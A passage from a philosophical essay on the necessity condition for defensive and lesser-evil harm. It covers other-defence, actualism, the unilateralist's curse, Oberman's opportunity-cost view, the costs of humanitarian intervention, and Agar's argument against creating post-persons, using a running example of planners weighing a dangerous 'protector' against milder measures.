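Sometimes the milder option is open only to someone else. Eggert's *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes two views of such cases. Suppose X can stop an attack by inflicting either ten or five units of harm, and Y can stop it by inflicting three. On an agent-centred view of necessity, each person considers only her own options. X may inflict five units and Y may inflict three, and necessity doesn't determine which of them should act. On a target-centred view, the target should suffer no more harm than is necessary to stop the attack, whoever inflicts it. Only three units are permissible, so if Y is willing to act, X must leave it to her.

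Eggert defends the target-centred view. People may inflict defensive harm to avert a threat, not to punish anyone, so it makes sense to keep the harm as low as possible. What a defender can do often depends on luck, such as whether he happens to have a weapon. If that kind of luck can affect what is necessary, it seems arbitrary to ignore the luck of having a capable rescuer nearby.

The view also protects bystanders. In one of Eggert's cases, a victim above a crocodile swamp can save himself only by knocking over a bystander, who will lose two toes. A rescuer can also save the victim, but a different bystander will lose one toe. Eggert thinks the victim may have to let the rescuer act instead. The harm would fall on a different person, but this doesn't matter because both bystanders are innocent and both actions would avert the same threat.

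If this is right, the planners can't ignore the Milder option just because another agency would have to carry it out. An agent-centred view would let a defence ministry that can build only protectors go ahead even if a health ministry was ready to use ordinary measures. That is hard to accept, because the people the protector might kill have no reason to care which ministry has which powers.

Other people might not act, though. Eggert considers a victim who believes there is a 90% chance that a rescuer will defend him. If the rescuer would save him with less harm, the victim's use of force is unnecessary relative to the facts. But he can't know that she will, so using force can be permissible relative to his evidence.

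Eggert thinks that when rescue is uncertain, whether the victim must wait for it depends on how serious the threat to him is and how badly he would harm others by acting. Suppose a trolley is heading toward him and a rescuer will probably stop it in time. If the trolley would kill him, he may divert it even though this would break a bystander's leg. If it would only break his legs, and diverting it would break a bystander's foot, he may have to risk waiting for the rescuer. His own injuries would heal and he could be compensated for them, whereas the bystander is certainly innocent.

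The planners' case differs from both because lives are at stake on each side. Suppose another agency is 90% likely to adopt the Milder option if the planners hold back, and will do nothing if they create the protector. At a weight of five, holding back has an expected total of 4,150 weighted deaths (0.9 × 3,500 + 0.1 × 10,000), against 6,000 for the protector. The planners should therefore hold back, as long as the other agency is more than about 62% likely to act. A 90% chance of a milder rescue can be enough to make a harsh one unnecessary if the harsh one would kill innocent people.

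These calculations treat the 90% as fixed, but the planners may be able to raise it. Eggert argues that someone who can persuade another person to use a less harmful means may have a duty to persuade them, unless that would be unreasonably burdensome. Suppose country A could stop a rogue state only by a war that would kill many innocent people, but country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. The war may be unnecessary if A can get B to act. So lobbying the health ministry is one of the defence ministry's options.

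Lazar makes a related point about cooperation. Three people each face a separate attacker. Acting alone, each can save himself only by killing, but together they could subdue all the attackers without killing anyone. No one can choose the joint plan by himself, but each can propose it and do his part if the others agree. If two of them have good evidence that everyone will cooperate and the third lacks such evidence, killing may satisfy necessity for the third but not for the other two.

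### Alternatives the agent will not take

The case is harder when the planners could carry out the Milder option themselves but predict that they won't. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discuss this problem in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. Nothing would prevent him from writing it, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less qualified who will deliver an adequate review.

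Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he should not, because they judge an option by what would actually happen if the agent took it, and if he accepted, the editor would get no review. They agree that he ought to accept and write, but they don't think it follows that he ought to accept, since he would not go on to write.

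The planners face a similar choice if the Milder option takes many years of work. Suppose they can reject the protector today, but they know they would then neglect the ordinary measures and end up with no protection. A possibilist compares the Protector option with what the planners could do, and rejects it because it results in 6,000 weighted deaths while the Milder option results in 3,500. An actualist compares it with what they would do, and accepts it because having no protection results in 10,000.

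Both views have troubling implications. If the planners follow the possibilist's advice and then behave as predicted, they will leave the population unprotected by choosing a plan they knew they would abandon. But actualism seems to let people excuse a harmful act by citing their own bad character. Under actualism, lazy planners are permitted to create a protector, but planners conscientious enough to maintain ordinary measures are not.

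Actualism excuses less than it seems to, though. It concerns an agent's predictable later failures, not a refusal to do something she could do now. If the planners can adopt the Milder option with one signature today, an actualist considers what would happen if they signed, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 3%. The planners have that option even if they will never sign. Likewise, the previous section's bystander, who would save five people only by killing two he despised, can send the trolley down the other track, and his unwillingness to do so doesn't justify killing the two.

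Even when the work takes years, the planners may be able to do something now to make finishing it more likely. They could pass a law that fixes the budget, hand the project to an independent agency, or sign a contract with heavy penalties for withdrawing. Professor Procrastinate could ask the editor to ring him every morning. Some philosophers take the middle position that a future action counts as an option if the agent's present intentions and decisions could secure it. An actualist has to consider these commitments too, because the planners can make them today and they would have good results.

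It also matters whether "we" means a group or one of its members. An official on the planning committee may know that her colleagues will block ordinary measures whatever she says. Once she has tried to persuade them, she may treat their refusal as fixed, but the committee as a whole can't treat its own refusal that way. If she votes for the protector because it is the best outcome she can bring about, her vote may be justified even though the committee's decision isn't.

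If the planners really can't bind themselves and will neglect the ordinary measures, the actualist gives better advice, because the people at risk shouldn't lose their protection for the sake of a plan that nobody will carry out. But this is a poor justification to offer the protector's victims. The planners would have to tell them that they were in danger because the planners couldn't trust themselves to do something safer. The planners would at least owe the victims more compensation than planners who never had a safer option, and there would be a strong case for replacing them with people who could carry out the safer plan.

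### Alternatives the agent has destroyed

Planners may also have had a milder option and lost it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a victim who can stop a would-be murderer by stunning him with a Taser or shooting him dead. The victim destroys the Taser and can then save his life only by killing. If necessity depended only on his present options, he would have made the killing necessary himself. It seems just as bad if he deliberately leaves the Taser at home on a day when he expects an attack. The objection to such conduct weakens as keeping the milder option available becomes more burdensome, since people don't have to carry every non-lethal weapon everywhere.

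Daniel Schwartz thinks killing the attacker may violate necessity in this case and still be permissible as the lesser evil. He distinguishes excessive harm, which is unnecessary but achieves something valuable, from wanton harm, which achieves nothing valuable. The victim's shot is excessive rather than wanton because it saves his life, while the attacker's violence is wanton. Schwartz thinks excessive harm is generally less bad, so the victim may inflict it to prevent wanton harm to himself.

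Jonas Haeg doubts that this distinction matters so much. Third parties seem to have no more reason to save someone from wanton violence than from excessive violence. And if several murderers attacked the man who had destroyed his Taser, he could apparently kill them all, even though several deaths are not a lesser evil than one. Haeg instead proposes an ahistorical standard of necessity, based only on the options a defender has now, and a historical standard, based also on how he came to have so few. He applies the ahistorical standard to defence against culpable attackers and the historical one to defence against people who threaten others without being culpable. Violating the historical standard makes the defence harder to justify but doesn't always make it wrong.

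Schwartz's argument doesn't help planners who have dismantled their ordinary protective measures, because the people their protector might kill aren't threatening anyone with wanton harm, and the catastrophe may not be anyone's doing. Haeg's view is more relevant. If a defender's past choices count when he harms someone who threatens him without being culpable, they should presumably count when he harms someone who poses no threat. One way to represent this is to raise the weight on inflicted deaths. If the planners' past conduct raised the weight from five to ten, the Protector option would be disproportionate even though the Milder option was no longer available.

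But the man with the Taser suffers for his own mistake if he has to hold back, whereas if the planners have to hold back, up to 100,000 people face an extra nine percentage points of risk, and most of them had no say in dismantling anything. It would be unfair to leave them unprotected to keep the planners from profiting by their negligence. The planners' history therefore seems a stronger reason for penalties and compensation than for forbidding the protector. The case for forbidding it is stronger if it would endanger outsiders, who didn't dismantle anything either and would gain nothing from its protection.

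The planners also need to check whether the milder option is gone or only delayed. The man can't build a new Taser during the attack, but a government can often rebuild a monitoring system in a couple of years. If it can, the planners have to compare the protector with rebuilding.

### The unilateralist's curse

Other groups besides the planners may also be able to create a protector. If several groups could each do it alone, the result can be bad even when all of them are careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper that argues for a principle of conformity.

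Suppose ten agents are each considering an act that would be harmful. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, and each will act if she judges it so. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them acts, even though each agent is 90% likely to judge correctly. The agent who acts will also tend to have overestimated the benefits.

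One remedy Bostrom and his co-authors suggest is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which might expose the mistake. This works well when they can talk freely, but it takes time, and a group that explains how its protector works may teach less careful groups to build one. The agents may also still disagree afterward.

An agent who can't consult the others could instead take their inaction into account. Suppose each of the ten is right 90% of the time, whether the act is beneficial or harmful, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. If one agent judges the act beneficial and learns that the other nine have independently judged it harmful, the odds that it is harmful are 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one, so she should not rely on her own judgement. In practice she rarely knows this much. The others may never have considered the act, or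 they may be holding back only because they have noticed that nobody else is acting. If all ten reason this way, nobody will act even when everyone thinks the act is beneficial.

A third remedy is to defer to the group. The agents could agree to act only if enough of them support it, or let one institution decide for all of them. The next table shows the effect of requiring enough support. The figures for a beneficial act are based on each agent having only a 60% chance of recognising the benefit, as might happen if people were suspicious of new and powerful things.

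| Agents who must approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 10 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% | 98.8% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.015% | 63% |

With these figures, requiring two more supporters removes most of the danger and blocks almost no beneficial acts, while requiring a majority would block more than a third of them. Different figures would favour a different threshold, and the planners would be guessing at all of them. The assumption that the groups judge independently is especially doubtful. If all ten rely on the same faulty forecast, they will all be right or all be wrong. The chance of a harmful act is then only 10%, but requiring more supporters does not reduce it.

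Deference has other drawbacks. The group may have a vested interest in leaving things as they are, and a dissenter may be right about a danger that everyone else has missed. Giving every agent a veto also creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken agent can block an option. If any one of ten agencies could block the Milder option, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it. The planners might then be left with only the protector.

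It makes sense to require more agreement for an act that is dangerous and hard to reverse than for one that is mild and easy to stop. Planners considering creating a protector on their own should count consulting the other groups beforehand as one of their alternatives. Under the earlier assumptions, a month's consultation would lead to about 75 more expected deaths, which is a small loss if there is a serious chance that the other groups would find a mistake.

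## When the alternative does a different good

So far, every alternative to the protector has been another way of preventing the same catastrophe. But the planners could also spend their money on a different problem. Suppose the price of the protector would pay for a vaccination programme abroad that was certain to save 9,000 children and harm nobody. The protector averts 9,000 expected deaths too, but it causes 1,000. If the vaccination programme counts as an alternative, the planners can't say that they had to cause those 1,000 deaths to save lives.

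### Oberman's revision

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take necessity to compare different means of saving particular victims from particular threats. On this view, vaccinating children can't make the protector unnecessary, however much good it does, because it does nothing about the catastrophe.

Oberman (2020) argues in *Killing and Rescuing* that the standard view of necessity is too narrow. He thinks a defensive killing can also be unnecessary because the rescuer could save the same people from a different threat, or save different people altogether. In one of his cases, an attacker is about to kill a victim, and a rescuer can stop the attacker only by killing her. A hiker nearby has a snakebite and will die unless the rescuer drives him to hospital at once. The rescuer has time to save either the victim or the hiker, but not both. Killing the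 attacker is necessary on the standard view because nothing else will save the victim, but Oberman thinks it is unnecessary because the rescuer can save a life by driving the hiker to hospital.

Oberman argues that a killing is necessary only relative to some end, and that the end has to be valuable enough to kill for. Suppose the rescuer could save the victim by killing the attacker now or by waiting a few minutes until she turns her back. Killing her is necessary for saving the victim *immediately*, but nobody thinks this justifies it, because a few minutes aren't worth a life. So an agent can't make a killing necessary just by describing his aim more precisely. Oberman thinks "saving the victim rather than the hiker" fails in the same way. If both are strangers to the rescuer, he has no reason to prefer one to the other, and the only end worth killing for is saving a life.

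In a second case, a woman has had a stroke that will paralyse her left side unless you inject her with a drug immediately. An attacker is about to inject her with a substance that will paralyse her right side, and you can prevent this only by killing him. You have time to do only one of these things, so she will lose the use of one side whichever you choose. If she doesn't mind which side it is, killing the attacker is no better for her than giving her the drug. Yet the standard view counts the killing as necessary, because nothing else would prevent the attacker's injection.

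The stroke case is convincing because the same person benefits equally either way. Extending its conclusion to a case where a different person benefits is more contestable. The victim loses nothing by waiting a few minutes, but she dies if the rescuer leaves with the hiker. Oberman has to say that her loss doesn't settle the matter because the hiker would lose just as much, which seems right if the rescuer is a stranger to both.

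The encyclopedia describes two similar cases. In Choice, an attacker is trying to kill Alice, and a defender can save her only by killing him. Meanwhile, a villain is trying to kill Vicky, and the defender can scare him off with a loud noise. The defender can't do both. Killing the attacker is necessary to save Alice but not to save a life, because the defender could save Vicky instead.

In Helen Frowe's Trolley Choice, two runaway trolleys are each heading for five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, and diverting the second would send it down an empty track. It seems clear that the bystander may not divert the first, and the obvious explanation is that he doesn't need to kill the workman to save five people. This case is closer to the planners' situation than Choice is, because the workman, like the protector's potential victims,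 threatens nobody.

The two trolleys needn't threaten the same number of people. If the bystander gives a death he inflicts five times the weight of a death he prevents, he may divert the first trolley only if it threatens at least five more people than the second. With the same weighting, a vaccination programme that saves 9,000 children is better than both the Protector option (net value 4,000) and the Milder option (6,500). Oberman's view could therefore rule out ordinary protective measures as well as the protector. This is a reason to examine the objections closely.

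### Four objections

Alice can complain that Oberman's view treats her unfairly. She and Vicky are in equal danger, so she might expect an equal chance of rescue, perhaps by a coin toss. Instead she gets no chance, because nobody can stop the man trying to murder her without killing him. It is hard to see why his life should count against her when he put her in danger. A defender of Oberman's view could reply that the rescuer is comparing all the harm each rescue would cause, as he would if saving Alice meant breaking a bystander's leg, and isn't ranking Alice below Vicky. That reply is more persuasive in Trolley Choice, where the person who would die is innocent and his life plainly ought to count.

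A father has a strong reason to save his daughter rather than the hiker, and Oberman accepts that killing her attacker may then be necessary. He says the same about soldiers and police officers whose duties prevent them from pursuing other rescues, though he adds that they could have chosen a career that didn't require killing. He also allows rescuers to disregard an alternative that would be too burdensome for them.

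Planners who work for a government can appeal to this exception, because they owe their own citizens protection. Suppose the two protective options endanger only outsiders. If the planners count saving one citizen as worth saving about 1.4 foreigners, the Milder option becomes better than the vaccination programme. The Protector option becomes better than the Milder option only if they count a citizen as worth more than 2.25 foreigners. A modest priority for citizens can therefore support the Milder option but not the Protector option. Even a modest priority is controversial when outsiders would die because of it. A father has weighty duties to his child, but few people think he may kill two other children to save her.

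Another objection is that murder is worse than snakebite, so preventing a murder is a separate end that only force can achieve. Oberman replies that an end can be important without being worth killing for. Committing murder might make the attacker's life worse, but she would hardly be better off dead. The murder might also insult the victim's honour, but the victim may have already defended it by resisting, and it isn't clear that somebody else can defend it for her.

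This reply seems right because only the difference between the two rescues matters. If the rescuer could save either person harmlessly, he might have a good reason to choose the one facing a murderer. But if saving her requires a killing, the extra value of preventing a murder rather than a snakebite death has to justify the killing by itself. The planners can't rely on the objection if the catastrophe is natural.

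Eggert takes a narrower view of necessity in *Necessity and Other-Defence*. She extends it across several possible defenders, but only when they share a defensive aim. She says it doesn't determine which of several aims to pursue according to how harmful each rescue would be.

There is a good reason to keep necessity within this limit. If liability depends on necessity, as internalists believe, and Oberman is right about necessity, then Alice's attacker escapes liability to be killed merely because Vicky also needs help. He could complain that the defender should have saved someone else, and it is hard to believe that a would-be murderer is entitled to that complaint. Even with Eggert's limit, it may still be wrong for the bystander in Trolley Choice to kill the workman, but the reason would have to come from another principle. McMahan has proposed a separate principle of opportunity costs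 for war, which would supply such a reason without changing who is liable. It makes little difference to the planners which principle applies, because their victims were never liable.

### Humanitarian intervention

The best real example is humanitarian intervention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* quotes a standard definition, in which a state uses or threatens force across a border, without the local state's permission, to prevent or end grave and widespread violations of foreigners' human rights. Intervening forces usually kill some innocent people, and the money spent on intervention could instead save other people from disease.

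*The True Costs of Humanitarian Intervention* (Valentino 2011) compares the cost of saving lives through military intervention and through measles vaccination. The American intervention in Somalia in the 1990s cost more than $7 billion and, scholars estimate, probably saved between 10,000 and 25,000 lives, at $280,000 to $700,000 per life. Even if a quarter of Bosnia's two million Muslims would have died without military action, an assumption Valentino calls highly unrealistic, the intervention there cost $120,000 per life saved. He puts the cost of saving a life through measles vaccination at $224.

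These figures need some correction. Valentino says that vaccination was 3,000 times as cost-effective as the Somali intervention, even on generous estimates of the lives saved by force. That ratio comes from the low estimate of 10,000 lives, and the generous estimate of 25,000 gives 1,250. His cost figure for vaccination also looks low compared with later estimates, such as the $3,000 to $4,000 per life that Oberman uses for the most cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. The table compares both prices.

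| Intervention | Cost per life saved | Ratio to a $224 life | Ratio to a $4,000 life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 25,000 lives saved | $280,000 | 1,250 | 70 |
| Somalia, 10,000 lives saved | $700,000 | 3,125 | 175 |
| Bosnia, 500,000 lives saved | $120,000 | 536 | 30 |

The cheapest opportunities also run out. Measles killed more than 160,000 people in 2008, according to Valentino. At $224 each, saving all of them would have cost about $36 million, roughly half of one per cent of the $7 billion spent on Somalia. The rest would have had to go to other programmes, probably at a higher cost per life saved. Some military spending may also cover soldiers and equipment that the state would have kept anyway, and only the extra spending could have bought vaccines. Even so, a gap of 30 to 1 or more leaves a lot of room for error.

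The number of lives saved by force is the least certain figure, since nobody observes how many people would have died otherwise. *Humanitarian Military Intervention* (2018), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, develops a method for estimating this number and applies it to 17 military operations of the 1990s. Some succeeded and others failed, so the average cost of past interventions is a poor guide to the next one.

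Slate Star Codex's *Military Strikes Are An Extremely Cheap Way To Help Foreigners* (2013) shows how much the answer depends on assumptions. This informal blog estimate measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. It puts the cost per quality-adjusted life year at $65 for the 2011 intervention in Libya and $75 for malaria charity, assuming that life in Libya became about 10% better after Gaddafi fell. If life became only 5% better, the cost of the intervention doubles to $130. The 10% figure looks optimistic, because a Belfer Center policy brief describes continuing insecurity in Libya and a rebellion in Mali. The rebellion began when Gaddafi's Tuareg soldiers returned home, and it led to the loss of Mali's north.

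Counting only the cost per life also leaves out the people the intervention kills. Valentino reports that American and UN troops killed at least 500 Somalis in one day in 1993 and up to 1,500 more during the rest of the mission. Most of the dead were women and children. If the total was 2,000, the mission saved between 5 and 12.5 people for each one it killed. Someone who counts each death inflicted as heavily as five lives saved could choose the mission over doing nothing, though only just at the lower estimate, but not over a vaccination programme that saved more people and killed none.

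Some of Valentino's alternatives don't depend on Oberman's revision. He also recommends helping people escape violence and looking after them once they have crossed a border. This saves the same people from the same threat, so it can make an intervention unnecessary even on the standard view. Foreign Affairs paired Valentino's article with another, and one of that article's co-authors agrees on the blog Duck of Minerva that early prevention protects civilians far more cheaply, but argues that intervention still has a role when prevention has failed. This is a good answer to someone who recommends only prevention, but not to Oberman, because a state that has failed to prevent a massacre can still buy vaccines.

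The political theorist James Pattison thinks opportunity costs come close to ruling out war altogether. He proposes "holistic necessity", which compares a war with other ways of addressing the same threat and with ways of addressing other threats. In his example, France could reduce a terrorist threat with a ground operation in Burkina Faso that would probably harm several innocent civilians, or use the same resources to pay the parties in South Sudan to stop committing atrocities. France would be wrong to decide which threat was more serious before considering the means, because the harm done by the ground operation is a reason to address the other threat.

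Pattison and Oberman disagree about which goods count in the comparison. Oberman includes only goods that could themselves justify war, while Pattison would include others, such as education. Pattison imagines a state that could either fight a terrorist threat or educate thousands of poor children, and thinks the state should take the lost education seriously. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that enough schooling could make it unnecessary to save people from a massacre. If it could, a large enough number of small benefits might outweigh any number of lives. Vaccination avoids this problem because it saves lives too.

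### If nobody would fund the harmless rescue

A government that decides against intervening rarely spends the money on vaccines instead. Oberman's own view takes account of what the agent will do, at least when she can save everyone. When the rescuer can easily save both the victim and the hiker, killing the attacker is necessary if she will in fact save both, but not if she will then leave the hiker to die, because she could have saved one life without killing anyone.

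Pattison thinks a leader's options can be narrower than her country's. If her parliament would pay for a war but never for an equivalent increase in aid, she has to choose between war and inaction, and a war may then be permissible. Pattison would condemn the voters and legislators who limited her choice. Victor Tadros agrees that states support humanitarian wars more readily than other humanitarian aid, but thinks such wars are still typically wrong. He would avoid condemning them because condemnation wouldn't get the money spent on anything better.

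Pattison's position is more plausible for a leader who has tried to persuade her parliament and failed. It doesn't excuse the parliament, even on an actualist view, because the parliament could vote for the aid today.

An agent might instead say that nobody was entitled to demand anything from her, so she can hardly be wrong to do some good. Joe Horton's all-or-nothing problem shows why this is puzzling. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can save one or both, but either way the building will crush your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice, but it seems wrong to save only one child when you could save the other as well without losing anything more. These judgements seem to imply that you should save neither child rather than one, which is hard to accept.

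Horton's solution is that whether you may do nothing depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. If you are unwilling to lose your arms, their loss can justify staying out. If you are willing to lose them to save one child, you can't use that loss as a reason not to save both, so you ought to save both. Horton similarly concludes that someone who is prepared to donate to charity can't cite the cost as a reason for sending the money where it does much less good.

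The same reasoning applies to a state that is willing to spend $7 billion on saving foreigners. It might have been entitled to keep the money, but if it is ready to spend that much on an intervention, it can't refuse to fund vaccines on the grounds that they are too expensive. It could still have another reason to refuse, such as special duties or legal limits on its budget.

Horton's case differs importantly from a harmful rescue because if you save only one child, that child has no complaint. In Trolley Choice, the workman has a very serious complaint if the bystander insists on the diversion that kills him. Suppose the bystander would lose his arms by diverting either trolley. He is willing to lose them to save the five whose rescue kills the workman, perhaps because he likes those five people, but not to save the other five. It is less absurd here than in Horton's case to say that he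 should do nothing rather than choose the worse rescue. But if he does nothing, five people he was willing to save will die, and they may well think that saving their lives justifies one death.

I wouldn't conclude that inaction is better in every such case, since the worse rescue might save a thousand people rather than five. But the workman doesn't lose his right because the bystander is stubborn. If the bystander can divert the second trolley but prefers not to, he can't tell the workman that killing him was the only way to do any good.

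### Whether lesser-evil acts are required

Frowe argues, roughly, that if doing nothing is permissible only because acting would burden the agent, then the bystander in the original Trolley case, who could act with little burden, must turn the trolley. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer (2022) set out this argument in *Lesser-Evil Justifications* and reject it. Its main premise is that people must minimise harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights and without bearing an unreasonable burden. Violating a right here means infringing it impermissibly. According to the argument, turning the trolley minimises harm, burdens the bystander little and infringes the workman's right permissibly, so the bystander must turn it.

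Critics have disputed each step. Some say that turning the trolley does violate the workman's right. Others say that becoming a killer is itself an unreasonable burden to force on someone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer accept Frowe's position on both points but reject the main premise. *Must we turn the trolley?* (2023) also rejects it and adds an argument from Frances Kamm that the bystander may leave the switch alone.

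Frowe allows that the reasons for and against turning the trolley could balance exactly, in which case the bystander may do either. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer argue that her premise should therefore require people to minimise harm only when the reasons for doing so outweigh the reasons against. This would be a small concession if reasons could only balance exactly, because the bystander would then have to turn the trolley if doing so also saved one extra person's leg.

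Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that the reasons can also be roughly balanced. Someone choosing between two otherwise identical law firms should take the job with the slightly higher salary. But someone torn between law and philosophy may still be torn after the law firm raises its offer a little, because the two careers are good in such different ways. They think the choice between saving lives and respecting a right not to be killed is more like the choice between careers. If the bystander may leave the switch alone when five lives are at stake, it may still be permissible to leave it alone when six are.

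They illustrate this with a simple model. If saving N people is enough to make infringing one person's right permissible, saving more than M × N people makes it obligatory. With N = 3 and M = 5, the bystander may choose freely when he can save between 3 and 15 people. Pushing the workman in front of the trolley infringes a more stringent right, so N might be 100, and the choice would be free when between 100 and 500 people can be saved.

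The figures are only illustrative, and Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that their proposal is at least as plausible as Frowe's. The fifteen people on the track may not be satisfied to hear that the reasons for and against saving them were roughly balanced. But Frowe's view also has an uncomfortable result, since it can require a reluctant bystander to kill when killing would otherwise be optional.

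The dispute also affects what the potential victims may do. Frowe thinks that if the bystander has a duty to turn the trolley, the workman may not stop him, even harmlessly. McMahan thinks the workman may not kill the bystander but may jam the switch to save his own life. Similarly, if the planners were obliged to create the protector, the people it endangered would have less right to obstruct it.

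Suppose no milder option exists. The protector averts nine deaths for each one it causes, so if the model extends to many people and to risks, the planners may either create it or refuse when N is 3. They would have to create it if the chance of catastrophe rose above about 17% and the protector still removed nine tenths of that chance, because it would then avert more than 15 deaths for each one it caused. If creating a new danger is harder to justify and N is 5, they would not have to create it until the chance passed about 28%. On Frowe's view, there is almost no range in which the planners may either create the protector or refuse. They must create it once its benefits outweigh the reasons against endangering its victims, unless doing so would place an unreasonable burden on the planners.

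Even on the more permissive view, someone who declines the protector needs the right reason. She may refuse because she doesn't want to endanger innocent people, but that is no reason to refuse a harmless vaccination programme and only a weak reason to refuse the Milder option. The Milder option averts 70 deaths for each one it causes, which is well above the model's threshold for an obligation to act, whether N is 3 or 5. Planners may therefore reject the protector, but they may not then do nothing unless the Milder option would demand an unreasonable sacrifice or they can do more good elsewhere.

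## Two proposals to create a powerful protector

Two proposals resemble the Protector option. One is to enhance some human beings so much that they become "post-persons", with a higher moral status than ordinary people. The other is to build superintelligent AI, which would outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Some writers recommend each proposal partly because it could save humanity from other catastrophes, but milder measures might provide some of the same protection.

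### Agar's argument against post-persons

A being's moral status affects how good a reason others need to justify harming it and how strong a claim it has to their help. Most people think a rock has no moral status, a sheep has some, and a person has more. Nicholas Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013), argues that there are probably levels above that of a person. He is answering Allen Buchanan, who thinks that anyone capable of practical reasoning is a person, and that reasoning better doesn't raise a person's status. Agar replies that this may be true only of moderate improvements. Similarly, a language school puts students of different abilities into its intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced class.

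Buchanan doubts that there is a higher status, because nobody can describe it. Agar thinks we should expect this, because anyone who properly understood the reasoning that distinguishes post-persons would be capable of it and so would be one of them. In his reply to critics, *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013), he argues that, similarly, a mouse that truly understood why people have a higher status than mice would itself be a person. Neiders (2015), in *Can There Be Post-Persons*, is less convinced, because practical reasoning may be like driving, where greater skill doesn't give a licensed driver extra rights. Agar doesn't claim certainty, but he thinks a moderate chance of creating post-persons is enough to make the attempt wrong, because the results would be so bad.

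Agar's objection starts with emergencies. McMahan thinks people may sometimes sacrifice a few innocent people to prevent a very large number of deaths, such as a few nuclear plant workers to save a town from a reactor accident. Sacrificing a post-person would require a larger emergency, so ordinary people would usually be the ones to die. Agar allows that if such emergencies stayed rare, faster scientific progress might make up for this. He worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing some people would greatly benefit others. Researchers may not perform lethal experiments on people even to cure a serious disease, but many people think they may perform them on monkeys, and post-persons might similarly be entitled to perform them on us.

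Whether post-persons would be entitled to sacrifice people depends on why researchers may not do so now. If it is because people are capable of practical reasoning, the same rule would bind post-persons. If it is because people have the highest status of anyone involved, people would lose this protection as soon as post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because beings of higher status already use those of lower status. For example, rabbits eat carrots, and people experiment on monkeys. But carrots and monkeys aren't persons on Buchanan's account, so these cases fit both explanations equally well.

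Agar assumes that post-persons would never treat ordinary people worse than morality allows. People they sacrificed would therefore have no complaint against them, only against whoever created them. He compares this with a food shortage caused by climate change, in which officials distribute the remaining food fairly and people who starve should blame the earlier choices that made food scarce. Persson's *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* (2012), a response to an earlier book by Agar, argues that only impermissible harm would give people a reason to prevent the existence of enhanced people. The food shortage is a good answer to this, because planners have a reason not to create a situation in which others will be justified in killing people, and they have to count those deaths when they assess proportionality.

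Agar doesn't expect ordinary people to get much in return. Monkeys take part in research on Parkinson's disease, but nobody would give a monkey an expensive new treatment while human patients were still waiting for it. He predicts that post-persons would likewise help ordinary people only after meeting all their own needs, unless technology made everything abundant. Nobody is obliged to create post-persons, so the simplest way to avoid their needs is not to create them.

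Agar weighs benefits such as scientific knowledge, productivity and medical treatment. His argument is weaker if post-persons could prevent a catastrophe, because diverting an asteroid saves everyone on Earth, whereas a hospital can reserve a drug for some patients. The claim that nobody has a duty to create post-persons is also harder to defend if creating them would save 100,000 lives, because beneficence is then a reason to do it. However, post-persons would be better protectors against some catastrophes than others. If they could stop a catastrophe entirely, ordinary people would be as safe as post-persons. If they could save only some of the people at risk, Agar's own view of moral status implies that they should save one another first.

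### Whether the harm could be compensated or outweighed

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that post-persons are possible but not that creating them would be wrong. He calls the harm Agar fears a "meta-harm" because its victims become easier to harm permissibly. He adopts Agar's concept of compensation, under which such a harm is compensated if the victim also gets enough benefits to end up no worse off overall.

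Douglas first objects to the comparison with monkeys. Monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them, and Agar has assumed that post-persons would mistreat nobody. Agar should therefore consider how monkeys would fare if humans treated them only as morality permits. If morality requires people to compensate the animals they harm, those monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people. Agar doesn't discuss whether morality requires such compensation, so his evidence doesn't show that ordinary people would lose overall.

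This dispute is about whether post-persons would bring a net benefit compared with a world without them, and the running example shows how much the answer depends on that baseline. Suppose post-persons would cut each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe from 10% to 1%. People would then be safer than if nothing were done, as long as the chance that post-persons sacrificed them was below nine percentage points. The Milder option leaves each person with a total risk of about 3.1%, so to improve on it, the chance of being sacrificed would have to be below about 2.1 points. If planners give each death they cause five times the weight, that chance would have to be no more than 0.5 points. Even if Douglas is right that the harm would be compensated compared with doing nothing, post-persons could still be a worse choice than ordinary measures.

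Douglas also argues that an uncompensated harm can be outweighed. He imagines a world like ours, with animals but no people, and a god-like observer who could add people. Their arrival would make the animals' lives worse, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer would be wrong to create them. Post-persons might have even better lives than ours, and if planners created them by enhancing existing people, those people might benefit too.

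These are questions about proportionality. A lesser-evil justification requires the agent to prevent a much greater harm, and neither of the benefits Douglas mentions is the prevention of a catastrophe. If planners never create post-persons, no post-person suffers from missing out on a good life, so sacrificing existing people for the sake of such lives needs a different and more controversial justification. The observer also has only two options. If he could create people who would treat the animals better, he would presumably have to do that instead, even if creating either group would be better than leaving the world without people.

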